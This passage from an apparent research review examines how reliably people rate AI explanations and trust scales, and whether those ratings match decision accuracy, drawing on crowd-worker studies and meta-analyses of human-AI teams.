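A longer questionnaire gets a higher alpha even if its items are no better. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.98 for 18 items about cognitive trust, which is based on judgement, and 0.96 for nine items about affective trust, which is based on feeling. Both figures imply an average correlation between items of about 0.73, so the difference comes from length alone.

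Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters. Suppose two workers' ratings of the same explanation have an average squared difference of 1.4, while any two ratings in the study have an average squared difference of 2.0. Alpha is then 1 − 1.4/2.0, or 0.30. It is 1 if workers agree perfectly, 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less than that. The earlier calculations about clustering used a closely related statistic, the intraclass correlation, to measure how alike one worker's results are. To measure agreement, researchers group the ratings by explanation instead of by worker, so that the correlation measures how alike different workers' ratings of the same explanation are.

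To measure a test-retest correlation, researchers ask the same people about the same thing twice. The *Interpersonal Trust Short Scale (KUSIV3)*, a three-item questionnaire about trust in other people, has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.67 and a retest correlation of 0.78, according to the German social science institute GESIS. A short scale whose items overlap only partly can therefore still give fairly stable scores. Trust in an AI is harder to retest, because people who have used the system in the meantime may have good reasons to change their minds.

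### What a single helpfulness rating allows

In the image-guessing game, one player answered a single question about the explanations once at each step. Cronbach's alpha can't measure the reliability of such a rating because it needs at least two items. Measuring agreement would require a second rater in the same position, but no other player had asked the same questions and collected the same clues. For a retest, the player would have to return to the same point in the game without remembering how it ended.

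Ray and colleagues could have checked whether players who gave generous ratings in odd-numbered games also did so in even-numbered ones. That would measure the reliability of a player's average rating, not of any single rating. The reliability of the correctness ratings is easier to check, because three workers judged each explanation from the same information.

Even with several raters per explanation, low agreement about helpfulness would be hard to interpret. A related question about a sink helps a player who hadn't thought of the sink and is useless to one who had. The two players can disagree completely and both be right. Suppose the variation in a set of helpfulness ratings has these sources:

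| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Some explanations are better for everyone | 20% |
| Some workers give higher ratings to everything | 20% |
| Some explanations suit some workers better than others | 30% |
| Random error | 30% |

Agreement among workers is only 0.20 because only the first source of variation affects all workers' ratings of an explanation in the same way. If the same workers rated the same explanations again after forgetting their first answers, the two sets of ratings would correlate at 0.70. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from lasting differences between workers, and only 30% of the variation is error. The 0.20 figure is the relevant one for a developer who must choose one explanation for all users, while the 0.70 figure is relevant for one who lets users pick their own style.

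### Averaging ratings

Researchers can reduce random error by averaging. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings when a single rating has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula for the reliability of an average rating is the same as the short form of Cronbach's alpha, with raters in place of items. If one rating has a reliability of 0.30, the average of three has a reliability of 0.9/1.6, or 0.56, and the average of nine has 2.7/3.4, or 0.79. Reaching 0.90 would take 21 ratings. The formula assumes that the errors are independent. This is probably closer to true for ratings from three workers in different places than for one worker's answers to three questions on the same screen, since the worker's mood can affect all three answers.

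Unreliable ratings also make correlations look weaker than they are, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation between an explanation's helpfulness and workers' performance is 0.5, but the helpfulness ratings have a reliability of 0.3 and the performance measure 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or 0.24. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size requires about 130 independent observations, compared with about 30 for a correlation of 0.5. Averaging nine ratings would raise the observed correlation to about 0.40. A weak correlation between ratings and performance can therefore mean that the two are unrelated or that the ratings are noisy, and only a reliability estimate can help tell which.

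The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. In the guessing game, a lucky clue could raise both the helpfulness rating and the chance of winning, which would make the observed correlation too high instead of too low.

Unreliable ratings are less of a problem for comparisons between groups. Random error doesn't systematically raise or lower a group's average, so the ratings can still show that workers prefer one kind of explanation. But with a reliability of 0.3, a study needs about 3.3 times as many workers as it would with perfectly reliable ratings.

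### Trust questionnaires

The trust questionnaire researchers use most often is older than the AI systems they study. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it for the US Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). In the standard version, people rate twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

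Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) note that the scale's developers tested single words, while the finished scale consists of whole statements. The developers didn't report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements.

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores of the five negative statements and average all twelve. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,485 people from Prolific. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. In one the AI worked well, and in the other it failed, for example by stating that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, they filled in the Jian scale and an eight-item trust scale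 by Hoffman and colleagues, which borrows from the Jian scale and others.

The researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Each group, or factor, may reflect a separate attitude. Two measures of how well a proposed grouping fits the data are RMSEA, which should be below 0.06, and CFI, which should be at least 0.95.

| Scale and grouping | RMSEA | CFI | Cronbach's alpha |
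|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, all 12 items together | 0.157 | 0.887 | – |
| Jian, trust and distrust separate, 10 items | 0.110 | 0.961 | 0.96 (trust), 0.86 (distrust) |
| Hoffman, all 8 items together | 0.073 | 0.986 | 0.95 |

Treating the Jian scale as a single trust score fits the data poorly. Separating trust from distrust and dropping two items improves the fit, but the RMSEA is still well above the recommended limit. The dropped items are "I am wary of the AI", which is equally related to trust and distrust, and "I am familiar with the AI", which is only weakly related to either. The Hoffman scale fits much better as a single score.

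Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann found much the same in 2023, when they tested both scales with an AI that estimated property values. They too had to drop items to get an adequate fit. Scharowski and colleagues point out that this AI always behaved well, so the test couldn't show how the scales perform when an AI deserves distrust. The US Army Research Laboratory has also re-analysed trust data using two factors for the Jian scale.

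Trust and distrust may be separate attitudes, but the wording of the items could also make them look separate. The Jian scale's trust items are all favourable to the AI and its distrust items are all unfavourable, so a worker who ticks 6 for every item will appear both trusting and distrustful. The Hoffman scale has only one unfavourable item, so its items could hardly have split into the same two groups.

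A scale can have a high Cronbach's alpha and still measure more than one thing. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave the Jian scale to 270 people from Prolific who had read short stories about an AI that performed well or badly. Alpha for all twelve items was 0.94, but the researchers' factor analysis again found two factors. Similarly, if twelve hypothetical items form two blocks of six, with correlations of 0.7 within each block and 0.3 between blocks, alpha for the whole set is 0.92.

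People who read about a good AI scored 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher on the trust scale than those who read about a bad one, so the scale did respond to real differences. McGrath and colleagues also developed a three-item version for studies that need to measure trust repeatedly without interrupting the task for long.

These reliability figures are probably higher than a typical study of explanations would get, because the AI in the tests ranged from excellent to absurd. Suppose true trust has a variance of 1.9 and error a variance of 0.1, which gives a reliability of 0.95. If everyone used the same fairly good AI, and the variance of true trust fell to 0.4 while the error stayed the same, the questionnaire's reliability would drop to 0.80.

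Changing the wording can also affect a scale's quality. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they use, and note that few researchers then recheck reliability. Other researchers write their own questions, as Yin and colleagues did for the speed-dating experiments, and this makes results hard to compare between studies.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2018) also proposes a scale for satisfaction with explanations. This scale is closer to a helpfulness rating than any trust scale is, because its items are about the explanation itself, such as whether it is detailed enough. The results for the paper's trust scale don't apply to this one. The paper also presents high Cronbach's alphas as results of validity analysis, but alpha measures only how closely answers to the items correlate with one another.

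### A predictability scale developed on Mechanical Turk

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire about how well people feel they can predict a system's behaviour. Six experts rated 60 candidate items for relevance and clarity. Mechanical Turk workers then rephrased the remaining items in their own words and explained their answers. Some workers said they felt neutral but chose 5 on a seven-point scale, where the midpoint is 4, so the researchers labelled every point in words, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

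Next, 200 workers each saw one of five versions of a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The versions differed in how predictable they were. The researchers used the workers' answers to cut the remaining twelve items to six, which had an average correlation of 0.804 and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.961. One overall score is usually enough, although the theory behind the scale distinguishes three aspects of predictability: whether people have seen enough examples, whether the system is consistent, and whether they can tell what it will do. Scores for the three aspects correlated at between 0.88 and 0.90, and a single factor fitted the data well (RMSEA 0.045, CFI 0.997).

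In a second study, 200 workers judged a real program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Alpha fell to 0.874, and the reliability of the three two-item subscales fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7. The first study's figures were probably too high, because the researchers used the same 200 workers to choose the items and to estimate their reliability. Differences between the five versions of the shape-sorting system accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores and also raised alpha slightly. Without them, it would have been about 0.95.

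Workers in the second study also filled in SIPA, an older scale that measures how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems. SIPA scores had a correlation of 0.856 with scores on the new scale. Schuff and colleagues regard the two scales as overlapping but distinct, partly because this correlation is lower than the average of 0.889 among their own subscales. However, the 0.889 comes from the first study, where the measurements were more reliable. Dividing 0.856 by √(0.874 × 0.852) corrects it for measurement error and gives 0.99, which would mean that the two scales measure almost the same thing. The correction may be too large, since workers answered both scales in one sitting and a passing mood could have influenced both. Still, the correlation gives little support for treating the scales as distinct.

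The trust scale in the same study had an acceptable alpha of 0.78, but its hierarchical omega, which estimates how much of the variation in total scores comes from something all the items share, was only 0.10. By that estimate, the total score mostly combines separate attitudes.

Neither Schuff and colleagues nor Scharowski and colleagues report a retest. They estimate reliability from agreement among items in a single sitting, so it is unknown how stable the scores would be a week later.

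### How far crowd workers agree

The most detailed evidence on workers' ratings comes from stories, not explanations. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had workers rate 200 short human-written stories from 1 to 5 on four qualities, with three workers per story. They repeated the task with new workers on three days, at the same time of day and with the same entry requirements. Three English teachers rated the same stories. The table gives average ratings, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets:

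| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, day 1 | 4.00 (0.21) | 4.11 (0.14) | 3.71 (0.27) | 3.37 (0.11) |
| Workers, day 2 | 3.86 (−0.03) | 3.92 (−0.03) | 3.71 (0.02) | 3.73 (−0.04) |
| Workers, day 3 | 3.98 (0.18) | 4.05 (0.13) | 3.46 (0.26) | 3.42 (0.07) |
| Teachers | 4.50 (0.19) | 4.38 (0.14) | 3.82 (0.25) | 3.69 (−0.01) |

On the second day, workers agreed about as much as if they had rated at random. Even the highest agreement, 0.27, gives the average of three ratings a reliability of only about 0.53 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Three ratings per item was the most common number in the 45 text-generation papers that Karpinska and colleagues surveyed.

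The average ratings also changed between days. Relevance fell from 3.71 to 3.46 on the third day, a statistically significant drop, even though the stories were identical. A few very active workers supplied a large share of the ratings, so part of the change may reflect which workers took part each day. Carelessness, which a later section covers, may also have contributed.

The teachers' alphas are no higher than those of the workers on the first day, even though all three teachers gave a story exactly the same grammar rating 35.5% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the workers. Krippendorff's alpha is low here because nearly all the stories were grammatical, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. When the teachers rated the relevance of stories by GPT-2, an early language model that often strayed from the prompt, their alpha rose to 0.54, while the workers' was 0.10. A low alpha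 can therefore mean that raters are unreliable or that the items hardly differ, as would be the case with a set of equally good explanations.

Workers rated GPT-2's stories as much less relevant when they also saw a human-written story for comparison. When workers saw only GPT-2's stories, they gave them an average of 3.44 for relevance, almost the same as the 3.46 that other workers gave human stories on the third day. When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, they gave the human stories 3.49 and GPT-2's 2.70. Coherence also showed a clear gap, with 3.83 for human stories and 3.39 for GPT-2's. The comparison helped workers separate the two kinds of story, but they still disagreed about individual stories within each kind, with alphas of at most 0.20.

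The heatmap ratings in the age-guessing experiment may have had the same problem as the separate story ratings, because no worker saw both real and random heatmaps. Besides a reference for comparison, practice may help. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle into the scale, while most workers rated only one or two.

Even experts disagree on some ratings. Two of the teachers met to discuss 60 ratings on which they had differed most. Before the discussion, they rated the stories again without seeing their old answers, and in about 20% of cases one of them no longer agreed with their own earlier rating. After discussion they reached consensus on 80% of the stories. They still disagreed on the rest because of how strict each teacher was.

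Few papers on AI explanations seem to publish agreement figures like these, and the nearest evidence about helpfulness again comes from research on generated text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of ways to evaluate generated text, cites a 2020 study that found usefulness very hard for crowd workers to judge and recommended experts instead. In *TuringAdvice* (2020), three Mechanical Turk workers compared the helpfulness of human and machine-written advice, and the researchers took the majority vote. A majority vote removes only some of the error. If each worker has a 60% chance of picking the better advice, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of nine about 73%. It also hides disagreement, because a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one.

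Raters can also disagree about what a feature of a text means. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked untrained people to tell human-written text from text by the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The raters did no better than chance with GPT-3, and they sometimes cited the same feature as evidence for opposite conclusions. Brief training with examples did not produce good agreement, according to the AI news site Synced (2021).

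### Generous and strict workers

Some disagreement comes only from how people use the scale. Suppose one worker rates three explanations 7, 6 and 5, and another rates them 4, 3 and 2. They agree on which explanation is best and by how much, but their ratings of each one differ by three points. Researchers can remove this difference by centring, which means subtracting each worker's average from that worker's ratings. Both workers' ratings then become 1, 0 and −1.

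In the earlier made-up breakdown of helpfulness ratings, centring would remove the 20% of variation that comes from some workers rating everything higher than others do, which would raise agreement from 0.20 to 20/80, or 0.25. The gain is modest because most of the disagreement was about which explanations helped whom. Some researchers also divide by each worker's standard deviation, so that someone who uses only 4 and 5 counts as much as someone who uses the whole scale. This can exaggerate small differences if a worker found all the explanations about equally helpful.

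Centring discards any information in a worker's average. The worker who gave 7, 6 and 5 may be generous, or the explanations may have helped that person more. Centred ratings can't show that one worker found every explanation useful and another found them all useless.

Centring would erase the result of an experiment with separate groups. In the age-guessing experiment, for example, each worker saw only one kind of heatmap, so every kind's average rating would become zero. Centring can also mislead when workers rate different explanations, because it would lower the high ratings of a worker who happened to see only good ones.

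Centring ratings on each worker's average also requires several ratings per worker. A single rating always becomes zero, and an average of two is a poor estimate of how generously someone rates. A mixed-effects model, like the one Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used for price estimates, works better for workers who gave few ratings because it adjusts their ratings only slightly.

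## Do ratings agree with what people do?

Workers could rate an explanation consistently and still be wrong about whether it helps them. To find out whether ratings are valid, researchers have to compare them with what people did. They can check whether the kind of explanation with higher ratings also leads to better decisions, whether people who give higher ratings perform better, or whether a person does better in the cases where they liked the explanation. These comparisons can give different results. For instance, a good explanation may raise everyone's ratings and scores, even though the workers who give the highest ratings are the least careful.

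Comparing one rating with another is not enough to show that either is accurate, because the same person gives both and could be mistaken in both. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, people saw visual explanations with or without commentary written by a language model. The commentary raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust, and people whose perceived understanding rose more also tended to report a larger rise in trust.

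### Judging the fat on a plate

Buçinca and colleagues ran two Mechanical Turk experiments with photographs of 24 meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One used a proxy task, a stand-in for the task researchers care about. Workers saw how much fat a meal contained and predicted whether the AI would say that fat made up more than a certain share of the meal's nutrients. In the other, workers judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation.

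The explanations came in two styles. One showed photographs of four meals the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 workers used both styles in turn. They trusted the AI slightly more with the photographs (3.55 out of 5, against 3.40 with the lists), and 62% said they would rather use that version. They correctly predicted 64% of the AI's answers with either style.

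When workers made real decisions, their preference reversed, and 63% preferred the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have to predict the AI's decision must study its explanations, so they like the style that takes less thought. People who only have to judge a meal can skip the explanation. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the same real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as most workers had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, but 11 people are too few to establish this.

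The second experiment also had groups without explanations and without AI:

| What workers saw | Workers | Trust, out of 5 | Helpfulness, out of 5 | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18 | – | – | 46% | – | – |
| Recommendation only | 19 | 3.17 | 3.26 | 68% | – | – |
| Recommendation with an explanation | 65 | 3.56 | 3.78 | 74% | – | – |
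| – of which ingredient lists | 65 | 3.68 | 3.92 | – | 81% | 48% |
| – of which example photographs | 65 | 3.44 | 3.65 | – | 78% | 63% |

Explanations raised trust, perceived helpfulness and accuracy, so in this comparison the ratings agreed with how people performed. The accuracy gain of six percentage points is less certain than it looks from the p-value of 0.02, because the test treated about 2,000 decisions by 84 workers as independent. If the intraclass correlation were 0.05, the p-value would be about 0.12. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report the same main results.

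The ratings were a poor guide to which style to use. Workers trusted the ingredient lists more, and 68% said they were more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, workers were right 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the photographs (p = 0.01). This test compares each worker's results under the two styles, so it avoids the clustering problem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study with a similar pattern, in which people facing wrong AI predictions did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

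### Higher ratings without better decisions

In many studies, the AI is much more accurate than the people it advises. In Lai and Tan's hotel study, for example, no group of workers did as well as the AI alone. In such a study, anything that makes workers follow the AI more will seem to help, even though the best policy would be to use the AI alone.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, while unaided workers in pilot studies scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. On the logic questions, the AI scored 65% and unaided workers 67%.

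They also used a demanding baseline. Workers who got no explanation still saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, for example 62.7%. Most systems of this kind can report their confidence, and that already gives people a reason to doubt some recommendations, so an explanation is worth adding only if it improves on showing the confidence alone.

On the beer reviews, workers scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was also higher than the AI's score alone. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation, workers scored 88%. With about 100 workers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the highlights runs from a loss of about 2.5 percentage points to a gain of about half a point, so the study was large enough to rule out a substantial benefit from them on this task. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy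 on the other two tasks either.

Bansal and colleagues suspected that poor explanations were to blame, so one of the researchers picked out convincing passages by hand to serve as "expert explanations". On the beer reviews, 53% of workers found these useful, compared with 38% for the explanations that software chose. On the book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. But workers were not significantly more accurate with the expert explanations on either task (p = 0.19 and p = 0.43).

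The researchers didn't test the difference in ratings for statistical significance, because they had not planned that analysis in advance. With about 100 workers per group, a simple test gives p-values of about 0.03 for beer and 0.15 for books. Workers probably preferred the expert explanations, but the evidence is modest.

Workers may also have had good reasons to rate the explanations as useful that accuracy doesn't capture. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 27% of those with beer reviews and 32% of those with book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. Someone paid by the task would naturally call that useful. Bansal and colleagues did not analyse whether explanations saved time, so we can't tell from their results whether these workers did read faster.

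*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows even more clearly that usefulness ratings and accuracy can diverge. In two experiments, 118 and 161 people from Prolific judged film reviews with an AI that was wrong half the time. The ordinary explanation highlighted words that had influenced the AI. The selective version greyed out the ones that a small model predicted people would consider irrelevant, such as "this" or "to".

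In the first experiment, participants trained that small model themselves by marking relevant words in ten reviews. They then rated the AI as more helpful than the control group did, said it made the task easier, and were more willing to use it. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the control group's (p = 0.09), and those who had chosen words freely did slightly worse. In the second experiment, the selection came from earlier participants' answers. On randomly chosen reviews, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%, but none of the three usefulness ratings rose significantly.

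Lai and colleagues conclude that people in the first experiment gave higher usefulness ratings because they had helped to shape the explanations. That is plausible, but those participants had also practised on ten extra reviews, unlike the control group. The choice of reviews explains much of the difference in accuracy. Everyone in the first experiment judged the same 20 reviews, and two of these caused an unusually large share of the mistakes. When the researchers reused these 20 reviews in the second experiment, selective explanations again made no significant difference to accuracy.

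### Ratings of single explanations

Average ratings can hide whether people recognise which explanations help them. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, examined this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They tested the students in person, not on Mechanical Turk, and collected 2,166 responses. The students predicted whether an AI would classify a film review as positive or negative, or whether another AI would estimate that a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

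Students predicted the AI's outputs without explanations, then predicted the same cases again after or while seeing explanations. In one version, they studied explained examples and then predicted the output for other cases. In the other, they saw an explanation of one output and predicted the AI's output for a slightly changed input. The researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs so that students could not succeed just by working out the correct answer. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain.

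Students also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The table gives average ratings and the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Method | What it shows | Film reviews: rating | Film reviews: change | Income: rating | Income: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for the main words or facts | 4.78 | +0.99 | 5.36 | +11.25 |
| Anchor | A rule that nearly always gives this output | 3.86 | +1.71 | 4.99 | +5.01 |
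| Prototype | A similar case from the training data | 4.45 | +3.68 | 4.20 | +1.68 |
| Decision boundary | Step-by-step edits that reverse the output | 3.85 | −1.93 | 4.61 | +5.27 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | 4.47 | +3.80 | 5.10 | +0.33 |

LIME on the income data had the highest rating and was the only entry with a statistically significant gain (p = 0.014). The composite had the second-highest rating on the same data but almost no gain. Across the five methods, average rating and average gain had a correlation of about 0.5 for each kind of data, so methods with higher ratings tended to have larger gains. But five methods are far too few to rule out chance, and most of the gains have margins of error of about nine points or more.

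Hase and Bansal then tested whether students were right more often about cases whose explanations they had rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction (95% confidence interval). For the income data, the interval was −2.6 to +5.3. Hase and Bansal write in the abstract that they "do not find that ratings are predictive" of how helpful explanations are. Both intervals include zero, but they also include an increase of five points per step on the rating scale, which would make ratings quite informative. In the paper, they acknowledge that these results do not rule out an association.

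Unreliable ratings would also weaken any observed association, as the attenuation formula shows. Even a strong association would not show that highly rated explanations improve decisions, because predicting an AI's output is what Buçinca and colleagues call a proxy task.

### When people who trust less score higher

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) found a negative relationship between ratings and performance. They recruited 136 people through Prolific, not Mechanical Turk. Each participant read eight short passages, saw an AI's answer to a question about each one, and judged whether the answer was correct. Four of the answers were wrong, but participants didn't know how many and got no feedback.

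Nine groups of at least 15 people saw different explanations or none. Some saw passages highlighted by other people, and others saw highlights from integrated gradients, a standard method for calculating which words influenced an AI. Participants rated the computed highlights lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the group that saw them scored highest, with 97 of 120 judgements correct (81%). The group with human highlights got 92 of 128 right (72%), and the matching group without explanations got 95 of 120 right (79%).

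These differences in score could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The evidence that ratings didn't match performance comes from comparing individual participants. Among the 106 people who saw explanations, those with higher scores tended to give lower ratings for trust in the AI (a correlation of −0.38), satisfaction with the explanations (−0.25) and helpfulness (−0.26).

Pafla and colleagues suggest that people who find an explanation convincing check the answer less carefully. But noticing the AI's mistakes could also lower people's trust. Participants rated their trust at the end, so anyone who had noticed that four of the eight answers were wrong had good reason to give a low rating. Trust ratings would then be valid judgements of the AI, even though they correlate negatively with participants' scores. Researchers could tell these accounts apart by measuring trust before participants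 see any mistakes, or by randomly assigning some people to an explanation designed to be more convincing.

### Why the AI's accuracy matters

An explanation can improve decisions by making people more likely to follow good advice, or by making them less likely to follow bad advice. If it makes them more likely to follow both, the overall effect depends on how often the AI is right. For a decision with two options, where a is the AI's accuracy:

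change in accuracy = a × (increase in following right advice) − (1 − a) × (increase in following wrong advice)

Suppose an explanation contains no useful information but sounds convincing, so people become ten percentage points more likely to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong. They also rate the explanation as helpful. The same explanation then has very different effects:

| How often the AI is right | Change in people's accuracy, in percentage points |
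|---|---|
| 90% | +8 |
| 75% | +5 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −4 |

Ratings and performance would therefore rise together in a study with a very accurate AI and move in opposite directions in a study with a poor one, but neither result would show that people can recognise a good explanation.

People often already follow nearly all of an AI's correct advice, so that rate has little room to rise. In the study by Pafla and colleagues, participants accepted 95% of the AI's correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. If a more convincing explanation raised these rates to 98% and 68%, decisions would improve only if the AI were right more than 87% of the time.

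The same reasoning applies to the photographs of meals. Compared with the example photographs, the ingredient lists made workers three points more accurate when the AI was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. If both figures are taken at face value, the lists are better only if the AI is right more than about 83% of the time. The AI was right 75% of the time, so the two styles produced nearly the same overall accuracy. But the three-point difference was not significant, so the true threshold could be much higher, or the lists may not be better at any level of AI accuracy.

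Bansal and colleagues found a similar trade-off. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to help workers when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, workers who saw these explanations did about 5% better than the baseline group when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, which may have taught workers to be cautious. The effect of an explanation therefore also depends on whether people can notice the errors themselves.

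The helpfulness ratings that Alipour and colleagues collected also pointed in opposite directions depending on whether the AI was right. The link between top ratings and wins in the image-guessing game may partly reflect how well the AI answered. Researchers can detect such a split by reporting ratings and performance separately for right and wrong AI outputs.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings sometimes agree with behaviour. They did for the overall gain in the meal experiment, the LIME result on income data, and trust in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments. Lai and colleagues found that, when they chose the reviews at random, selective explanations raised both accuracy and perceived understanding. In the age-guessing experiment, average errors were smaller with the higher-rated kinds of heatmap, but the differences in error were small enough to be chance.

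Ratings seem to work better for detecting large differences, such as between an explanation and none, or between a sensible explanation and an obviously bad one. They are less dependable for choosing between two reasonable designs, which is the choice developers usually face. This pattern is tentative and comes from a handful of experiments. The human-picked passages in the study by Bansal and colleagues don't fit it well, because workers noticed an improvement in quality that made no measurable difference to their decisions.

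Perceived helpfulness may also matter in itself. Buçinca and colleagues note that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and its explanations at all. An explanation that helps each reader less can still do more good overall if more people read it. Suppose one explanation raises accuracy by six points for people who read it, but is so tedious that only 30% do. Another raises accuracy by three points for its readers, and 80% read it. The average gain across all users is 1.8 points for the first and 2.4 for the second.

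Paid experiments are poorly suited to testing this argument, because workers usually see the explanation whether they want it or not, and they finish within an hour. A better test would be to let people use a system for weeks and record whether they keep opening the explanations. The competitive version of the image-guessing game came closer to this than most experiments, because players gave up points to see explanations.

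The adoption argument also depends on the explanation helping the people who use it. If the popular explanation lowered accuracy by three points instead of raising it, its popularity would increase the harm, with an average loss of 2.4 points across all users. Developers can use ratings to estimate how many people will use an explanation, but they need to measure performance to learn whether it helps them.

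### Pooled evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it can detect effects that are too small for any one of them to detect. The most relevant comparison here is between AI advice with an explanation and the same advice without one. Pafla and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, who found only nine suitable studies among hundreds. They found no significant effect of adding explanations on how well people classified cases. One estimate was a difference of 0.07 standard deviations. A single experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

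Larger meta-analyses test more broadly whether people do better with AI than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It reports Hedges' g, the difference between two means in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

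According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Most experiments on explanations use decision tasks, often with an AI that outperforms the workers, and these are the conditions in which people tend to make the AI's results worse.

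The same team later used AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the numbers for a much larger analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The overall pattern is similar. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 54 experiments had measured the AI alone, so the second figure rests on a small part of the evidence.

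*AutoAnalysis* also looked for moderators, features of studies that go with larger or smaller effects. People gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But this comparison is between different experiments, not between people randomly assigned to see an explanation or not, and the experiments with explanations may also have used better AI systems or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator separately, did not correct for the number of tests, and describe the results as exploratory. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

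None of this tests whether ratings are valid, because *AutoAnalysis* excluded papers that measured only people's subjective experience and pooled only performance. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) instead pooled trust across 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Differences in explainability would then account for about 4% of the variation in trust. The paper calls this correlation both "moderate" and "weak", but it is weak by the paper's own thresholds.

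The narrow confidence interval is only for the average correlation, and individual studies can differ widely from that average. Atf and Lewis attribute 78% of the variation between the results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Based on their estimate of how much the studies differ, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.37. There is also some doubt about the data, because Atf and Lewis report that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation but don't explain how they obtained correlations from them.

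The other 60 studies used questionnaires, so the result mostly concerns what people say about their trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured reliance instead, using explanations that show which changes to the input would have changed the output. Explanations with a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those with a single value had no significant effect. Ranges made no difference when the researchers hid important facts about the case, because participants in every group then relied on the AI most of the time.

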